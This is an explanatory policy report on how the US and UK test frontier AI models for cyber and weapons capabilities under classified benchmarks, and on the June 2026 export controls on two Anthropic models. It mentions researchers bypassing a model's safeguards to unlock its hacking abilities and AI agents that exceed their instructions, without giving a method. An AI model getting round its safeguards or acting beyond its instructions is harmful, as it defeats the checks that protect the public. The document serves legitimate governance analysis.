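# How governments can act on classified evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities

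## Why some AI test results are secret, and what that does to a government decision

A classified capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, where the methods, the results or the threshold for concern are officially secret. Governments run these tests because the strongest models can already carry out parts of a computer attack without human help, and because officials worry that a model might help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. An official who learns from a secret test that a model is dangerous may want to delay its release, limit who can use it or have it switched off. The company that must obey may not be allowed to see the evidence, and its customers are even less likely to see it. Governments have faced this problem for decades in older areas of national security law, such as financial sanctions and the screening of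 foreign investment.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures whether a model can complete a dangerous task when asked, with as few obstacles as possible. For example, in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average.

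UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access. They also noted that nobody was defending the simulated network, that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the designers had deliberately included a workable attack path. The score is therefore evidence about a laboratory task. Deciding what it implies for hospitals or power stations takes further judgement, and competent people can disagree.

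A safeguards test instead measures whether the public version of a model will refuse to help. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, covers both kinds of test. For the capability tests, CAISI ran American comparison models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. For the safeguards tests, it used the public configuration. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks in developing exploits (code that uses a software flaw to carry out an attack).

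The two kinds of result can conflict. CAISI's biology test, for instance, recorded whether a model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that is useless to a weapon maker could therefore fail the test, and a very capable model could pass it because its filters hold for now. An official needs to know whether the problem is a weak filter or the model's underlying ability, since a developer can often repair the filter, but the ability stays in the model. Anyone can download the internal parameters of an open-weight model, and users can then remove its refusals altogether.

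### Who runs the tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and by May 2026 it had testing agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. When it announced the newest three agreements, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. In autumn 2026 the centre was renamed CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its leading role in "unclassified evaluations".

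The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, is responsible for the secret part of cyber testing. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, its director decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability. The NSA's deputy director has said the agency wants access to "all the models" on the market, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026).

The Energy Department handles nuclear questions, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees the American weapons laboratories. In April 2024, the NNSA began testing one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

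Britain has concentrated the work in UK AISI, which has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023 and publishes many of its results. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, and reported in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing research. People quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said White House officials had asked the centre in June to stop its public assessments. Its reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, still came out in July.

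### Who can make a result secret, and why

Running a test and classifying its result are separate powers. The general American rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which reserves original classification to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other designated officials, and those to whom they delegate the authority in writing. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The information must also fall into a listed category, and the government must own it, control it or have had it produced. A scientist at NIST who lacks this authority cannot make a finding secret on her own. If her test uses classified material, however, she has to carry that material's markings over into her report, which makes the result secret too.

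Several of the listed categories fit AI tests closely. One protects intelligence sources and methods. An NSA test might imitate a technique that a foreign service uses, so publishing the test would reveal to that service what the NSA knows. Another category covers the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. ExploitBench, a public test that CAISI relies on, uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and gives the model the patch for each. Because those patches already exist, publishing the test does little harm. But describing a test built on an unpatched flaw would reveal how to break in.

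Test methods can also need protection because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a private software test built by CAISI, although Z.ai claimed the model's coding ability was roughly between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. An evaluator can keep questions private without classifying them, as CAISI did when it withheld this test but published the scores.

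Knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is itself hazardous. To grade a model's answer about bomb design, an examiner needs the correct answer, which is secret. Anthropic faced this problem when it worked with the NNSA on a filter to detect dangerous nuclear queries. The NNSA could not share some of what it knew, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test cases. The filter caught 94.8% of the weapons queries among them and raised no false alarms. These are good results, though they are weaker evidence of how the filter would perform on real traffic. The method still shows that two parties can do useful work that depends on secret information without exchanging it.

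Officials may classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something new. A table of which publicly known attacks an unreleased model can perform might qualify.

The Obama administration's order also limits classification. It forbids classifying information to conceal error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and where there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information is supposed to stay unclassified. When only a small part of a document is secret, officials should move that part into a classified addendum whenever practicable. These limits would help developers if they could enforce them, but the rule about doubt creates no right that a court can review, and the order's internal procedure for challenging a classification is for people who already have authorised access.

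### A secret test, a secret rule and a secret reason

People who complain about secrecy in AI testing are often complaining about different things. Similarly, a driver stopped for speeding would have a different grievance in each of these cases: the police refuse to explain how their radar gun works, they refuse to tell drivers what the speed limit is, or they take away his licence and refuse to tell him what he did.

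The radar gun corresponds to a secret test, where the developer knows what counts as too dangerous but cannot see how the government measures it. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, thinks this is tolerable. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she points out that export-control rules have for decades set public limits, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their duties without seeing those methods.

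The threshold itself can be secret. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, leaves the threshold to a classified process and provides for sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate". Brianna Rosen of IAPS, a think tank, observed that the order does not specify which factors will count or how much the public will learn about them. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether their model will face review. Secrecy has some merit, because a published threshold gives companies a reason to stop just short of it, and De Mooy concedes this about thresholds based on computing power. She proposes publishing a rough screen that developers can use to predict whether they will face a review, while keeping the detailed tests secret.

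A secret reason is worse for the company subject to the order. When the government issues a binding order and withholds the facts that led to it, the company doesn't know what to correct or deny, even if the order rests on a published statute and an ordinary test. This risk is practical, since the June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models kept them out of use for nineteen days.

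These forms of secrecy can occur together or separately, and each needs a different remedy. Outside experts with security clearances can rerun a secret test. A public screen removes much of the problem with a secret rule. If the reason is secret, I see no substitute for telling the company something about the case against it.

For a secret reason there is no real substitute for telling the company something about the case against it.

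### The parts of a fair procedure

Lawyers call the file of evidence and reasoning on which an agency bases a binding decision the administrative record, or simply the record. For a finding about an AI model, it would identify the exact version tested and include the settings, the scores with their margins of error, and an explanation of why those scores meet the rule. The secret portion goes into a classified annex. Officials need to assemble the file before they decide, because a file written afterwards shows only how they later justified the decision.

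Notice means telling the affected company what the government has done or intends to do, and under what legal power, preferably while the company's response can still change the outcome. De Mooy proposes that notice include the evidence, the reasoning and the standard applied, with narrow redactions for national security.

When redactions would remove the explanation, the government has to provide a summary instead. The company needs a gist, a statement of the essential case against it that leaves out secret sources but gives enough detail for the company to respond. Everyone else needs a public summary of the finding and the action taken on it. De Mooy would allow technical findings to be classified, but never "the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself".

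In an independent review, a judge or another agency that did not make the decision can see the secret evidence and change the result. If only the government's lawyers are present when a judge reads the secret annex, the judge has to think of the objections the company would have raised. Few judges have configured a language model, so they may miss the technical ones.

Periodic review requires the government to re-examine a restriction at fixed times and then renew, change or end it. This is especially important for AI. By the time UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, four publicly released models had already completed the same simulated attack, so an ability that might once have justified special treatment was no longer rare. But under the 2009 order, an official who cannot set an earlier date normally marks information for declassification after ten years, so a restriction could end long before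 the public may read the reasons for it.

Participation under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company that wants notice or review has to rely on some other law.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government can restrict a model because of a mistaken finding, or fail to act in time on a correct one. Procedures designed only to prevent mistaken restrictions tend to be slow, while those designed only to prevent delay tend to leave the company out of the process.

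Findings can be wrong even when evaluators act in good faith. UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and warned that the margin of error was wider than for other models. Graders can also misread what happened in a test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how AI agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that checking only the final answer can miss a serious mistake along the way. Small choices in the set-up can also change the scores. On mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and without it GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10%.

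The last example suggests that hearing from the developer can help examiners as well as the developer. An examiner who had not known about the prompt would have underestimated the model. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same mistake could lead officials to allow a model they should have stopped.

Time is the harder constraint. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the executive order's review window of up to 30 days may be too short to identify the risks. But waiting is also risky. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models match the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a six-month dispute may end around the time anyone can download a model with comparable cyber capabilities.

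Some of these errors are also easier to undo than others. A company can switch a hosted model back on once the government lifts a mistaken order, although its customers will have gone weeks without it. Nobody can recall open weights after thousands of people have copied them. Early testing is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, but according to ExecutiveGov, the White House told developers in August 2026 that its testing programme would exclude these models.

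## How the United States reaches a classified finding about a model

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find large numbers of previously unknown software flaws. Under Section 3 of the order, officials build a secret test of hacking ability, choose the level of ability that calls for extra care, and decide which models reach it. The government can do this on its own authority, but everything after that requires the developer's consent. The developer of such a model may give the government early access for up to 30 days, and agree with officials on which outside organisations will get the model next.

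### The benchmark and the threshold

Three parts of the government share the job of building the test: the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Pentagon) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The text published by the White House gave them 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. Maintaining it matters because a test is no longer useful once every new model passes it.

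They had to consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House; the President's science adviser; and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the head of NIST. Commerce's role was still unsettled in May, when the department and spy agencies disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). An analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), lists the Commerce Secretary's inclusion among those consulted as one of two notable changes from the draft that Trump rejected that month.

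The same officials must determine the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the order deals only with hacking, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would stay below the threshold, however alarming its biology results. Evidence about biological or nuclear weapons has to reach decision-makers by some other route, such as CAISI's testing agreements.

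The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the benchmark as one "against which industry may assess their models". A company probably could not do this alone with a classified test. It could hand the model to government evaluators, or have employees with security clearances run the test in a secure facility. But most laboratory staff have no clearance, as a critic of the order points out in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The engineers who would have to fix a problem might therefore be unable to read the description of it.

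### The determination

Under section 3(a), the Director of the NSA decides whether a model exceeds the threshold. He must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials, but he doesn't have to follow their advice. He isn't required to consult the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, although both help design the test. A NIST scientist could help write the benchmark but have no formal say in whether a particular model exceeds the threshold.

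This wording is ambiguous. The only determination mentioned just before that phrase is the choice of threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold and nobody in particular applies it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) gives the more usual reading, that the director decides which models meet the threshold. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd reads the passage as giving the agencies joint responsibility for the threshold and letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers. The usual reading makes the most sense of the section, since somebody has to apply the threshold and the order names no other candidate. Still, if an agency relied on a finding in court, its lawyers would want to know exactly whose decision it was.

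The order also omits most of the rules a lawyer would expect for such a decision. It sets no deadline for the finding and does not require the director to write down his reasons, inform the developer or reassess the model later.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected to this on the day of the signing. He wrote that the NSA decides through a secret benchmark that a developer can neither see nor contest, and Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about models on sale, which the NSA can access as a customer. But nothing in the order lets the NSA demand a copy of an unreleased model, so the agency has little to measure if the developer keeps the model to itself.

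### Thirty days, then the trusted partners

Under Section 3(b), developers who take part can ask the government whether a model still under development would count as covered. They can then give the government access to a covered model, under agreed rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to selected partners, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and software companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. Government access could begin on 1 September. The order does not limit how long the partner stage lasts, so the whole process could take much longer than a month.

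The rejected draft allowed 90 days for the review, and according to BGR some industry officials had pushed for 14. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the longer period, called the change a "game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying their releases. They can avoid a delay only if the review fits into time they would have spent on final preparations anyway.

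The idea of trusted partners follows Anthropic's earlier approach to Mythos. The company gave a preview version to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence, instead of releasing the model, so that they could repair flaws before attackers learned of them. Section 2 of the order similarly tells CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A finding that a model is dangerous can therefore also be a reason to give more defenders access to it.

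Developers and officials choose the partners together, and the order's only criteria are secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure. Early access is valuable to a bank or a software company, so favouritism is a concern. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, who warned that the arrangement could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. In theory, a developer can protect itself by refusing to choose partners jointly, since this step is as voluntary as the rest, but an organisation left off the list does not have that option.

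### What the finding does in law

The finding has no legal force by itself. Section 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on the development or release of models. A developer may still publish a model after the NSA director decides it is covered, and the order provides no penalty for doing so.

Under Section 5(c), the order gives no one enforceable rights, so a developer who thinks the NSA tested the wrong version of its model or misread the results cannot use the order to demand the evidence, a hearing or a correction. The developer can still complain informally, and officials may listen.

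Pairing these clauses makes some sense, because a label without legal consequences needs less procedure than a ban. The problem arises when another agency uses the finding to support a binding act under a different law. Section 3(c) limits only section 3, and section 5(a) preserves the powers agencies already have from Congress. The Commerce Department can therefore restrict exports of a covered model just as it could before June 2026. If Commerce relied on the NSA's finding, the developer would face a restriction based on a judgement it had no chance to dispute when officials made it. Whether the developer could dispute the judgement later would depend on the law Commerce used.

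### What is known of the August framework

Section 3(b) requires officials to design the voluntary arrangement with developers, usually called the framework. A White House official told Axios that it was complete by the 1 August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official said the document was unclassified but that this did not oblige the administration to circulate it. The White House has not published it, and the group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026).

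Officials went through the framework with companies at the White House on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites unnamed people who said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Almost everything reported about the framework's contents also comes from unnamed people, whose memories may be imperfect. *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said that attendees were not allowed to scan or photograph the document.

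Multiple sources told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source later joked to Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

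If this account is correct, the framework and the order define the same term differently. The order uses a threshold of cyber capability, whereas "state-of-the-art" depends on how a model compares with its competitors. A model could qualify in March and stop qualifying in September because a competitor has overtaken it, even though it is no less capable. An open-weight model could exceed the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the framework. Officials may have meant the extra conditions only to decide which models go through the review, not to change the NSA's finding. The available accounts don't settle this question, and a developer would need the answer to predict its own position.

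The exclusion of open-weight models is better supported than the rest because several outlets reported it separately. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. On the day officials told developers about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Cairncross is also one of the officials the NSA director must consult.

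The exclusion has a practical defence. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Foreign developers do have little reason to cooperate, but this is a weaker reason for an American company to skip the review before publishing weights that it can never take back. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some American open-weight companies are unhappy to be left out because they fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

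According to the unnamed sources, the model would spend the 30 days in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company's employees would have limited access. A group of administration officials, rather than a single office, would carry out the review. Officials asked for models as close to release as possible. That gives better evidence, because evaluators test nearly the same product that customers will use. It also makes a delay more likely, because a company that submits a finished model and restricts its own staff's access for a month is probably waiting for the government before releasing it.

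It is unclear how much of this process has operated. In August the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Late that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke of many conversations with developers, but Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that companies had begun providing models through the programme. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed its coverage and its effect on sharing models with foreign governments as unresolved. None of these accounts identifies a model that the NSA director has formally found to be covered.

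### The NSA sets the standard and applies it

The NSA helps build the benchmark, its director has the final say on the finding, and the threshold is secret. An agency in this position could lower the threshold to catch a particular model, or raise it to spare one, and outsiders could not tell. Even an honest agency may be slow to notice a flaw in a test it designed.

It is not unusual for one agency to both run tests and set standards. The American road safety agency crash-tests cars and sets safety standards, as the Associated Press pointed out in a comparison with AI testing. But that agency publishes its crash data, so car makers and university engineers can challenge its conclusions, whereas the NSA's benchmark results may never reach the people best placed to find a mistake.

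The NSA also wants to use these models. It has been trying out a version of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. Under a separate June 2026 directive, defence and intelligence agencies must get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. A finding that a model is covered can lead to early government access, so the NSA has a reason to apply the label broadly. It also has a reason to play down the dangers of a tool it has come to rely on. No public evidence shows that either motive has affected a finding, but outsiders cannot check because the process is secret.

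The case for the NSA is that it knows more about real attacks than any civilian agency, and much of that knowledge cannot leave classified systems. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan quotes her. Moving it would not guarantee independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had recently asked staff at CAISSI, the civilian testing centre, to report to it informally. A smaller change would be to keep the benchmark at the NSA and let outside assessors with security clearances check how the agency applies it.

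### Is the arrangement voluntary?

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and the fact sheet contrasts Trump's cooperation with industry and what it calls the top-down regulation of the Biden years. Just Security, a legal analysis site, notes that the order cites no statute that could support mandatory licensing, and argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it without one.

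Critics reply that companies have good reason to treat the government's requests as orders. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, bases this argument mainly on events in the summer of 2026. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on the two Anthropic models. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day.

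Altman's comment makes it hard to argue that OpenAI simply preferred a cautious launch, but it doesn't prove that the company feared Anthropic's fate. OpenAI may have thought the request reasonable, or wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer. A person familiar with the August discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Such pressure is weaker than a threat, though a company may find it just as hard to ignore.

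The complaint also comes from the right. According to Nolan, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested in June that the restriction on Anthropic might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

I would separate two claims here.

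The events of June and July strongly suggest that the administration can get a developer to hold back a model by asking. But they are weak evidence about the August framework, because they preceded it and because the export controls on Anthropic rested on a different law. None of these critics describes what would be the clearest test, a developer who declined the framework's review and then suffered for it.

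A company that agrees to an informal government request also has no order to challenge in court, which weakens the reassurance Just Security draws from judges' power to strike down an unlawful licensing rule. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Developers would then face a public legal duty instead of an informal request, but they could challenge it.

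### The White House Accord and developments to December

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). It makes the companies responsible for checking their own models. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including for biosecurity and chemical threats, which the June order does not cover. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

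The Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore hire different auditors, use different tests and both report success. The signatories did agree to meet and develop common standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the Accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

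Officials and the signatories added dates at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. These dates make it easier to notice a company that falls behind, but the Accord remains voluntary. An auditor's report under the Accord has no stated role in the NSA's finding, although it might contain evidence the NSA would want.

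Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. At its first meeting, in October, it planned a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and other problems, but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Under its reported charter, it has 120 days to write a report on subjects including standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The charter also includes the question of whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches.

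The agencies named in the June order have published some unclassified work. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions. The NSA contributed through a new Super Intelligence Security Center, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat, but did not identify the affected systems. As far as public reporting shows, section 3 of the order was unchanged in early December 2026.

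## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models away from foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. This is the closest real case of a government stopping an AI model on evidence it did not disclose. The reported trigger was a finding by Amazon, an Anthropic investor and business partner, that users could get around the safeguards on one of the models, rather than a classified capability evaluation. The government has not published a classified test behind the order or confirmed that one existed.

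### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards meant to block hacking tasks, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and UK AISI were among those who had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic as saying the government had approved the release.

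Amazon's researchers then bypassed the safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstruct what happened next in *The week that changed AI*. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and added that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him. On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

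Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company needed a licence "until further notice" to export either model to any country, or to give access to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

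Some of those who lost access had no plausible connection with a foreign military. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian programmers in Canada. UK AISI was still evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order therefore interrupted an allied government's tests, which might have helped establish how serious the problem was.

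Anthropic's technical staff spent the next two weeks in talks with officials. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under export controls although it had the stronger safeguards, presumably because the general public would regain access to it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day.

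### The government's reasons

The administration gave no full public account of its reasons, and what officials told reporters doesn't quite fit together.

Most accounts concern the bypass. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote on X that the government had warned Anthropic about it, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called it a minor risk and refused to fix it. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If that is right, the safeguards failed at their main purpose.

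Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The regulation he relied on requires such a risk, but according to Bloomberg he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Officials may also have been concerned about who already had Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used the model. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this when they discussed the bypass and the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111, and officials suspected that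 one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China.

Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

These reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic could repair a safeguard or cut off a customer, but it could not strengthen the government's networks. The bypass does not explain the restriction on Mythos 5 well, since Anthropic had deliberately given that model's users fewer safeguards. Worries about who had access would explain the restriction better, but the evidence for those worries comes from anonymous sources, and the government has not confirmed it.

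### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had exposed nothing attackers could not get elsewhere. It later tested other models against the findings in Amazon's report. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says several less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model it tested could match the report's most serious result. If so, taking Fable 5 offline did little to hinder an attacker.

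These were the company's own tests, and it had a strong commercial reason to find the problem small. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. But the claim that the bypass was narrow contradicts the claim that it opened up the full abilities of the stronger model, and outsiders cannot decide between them without seeing the evidence.

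Anthropic also objected to the standard. It thinks no developer can currently make a model whose safeguards can't be bypassed, so a rule that one narrow bypass justifies a recall would stop almost all new releases. This is a good argument against such a rule, but the government never said it was applying one. Officials may have thought a bypass mattered more in a model with unusual hacking ability, which would be a reasonable distinction.

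The two sides even disagree about the phone calls on 12 June. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. A short written notice describing the problem, sent before the order, would have settled much of this disagreement.

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wanted Congress to create a process for doing so that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this order did not fit that description.

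### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a stated activity. The power belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian technology with military uses. BIS can publish a rule for all exporters, but its regulations also let it inform a company "individually by specific notice".

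Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the usual practice. Commerce fairly regularly sends these letters to American exporters of semiconductors and chip-making equipment about particular Chinese customers that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The government keeps the letters private, and a broader public rule often follows. This method makes sense in such cases because officials can stop a shipment quickly without alerting the buyer or other exporters. In Anthropic's case, there was no particular buyer, and the company publicly announced the order within hours.

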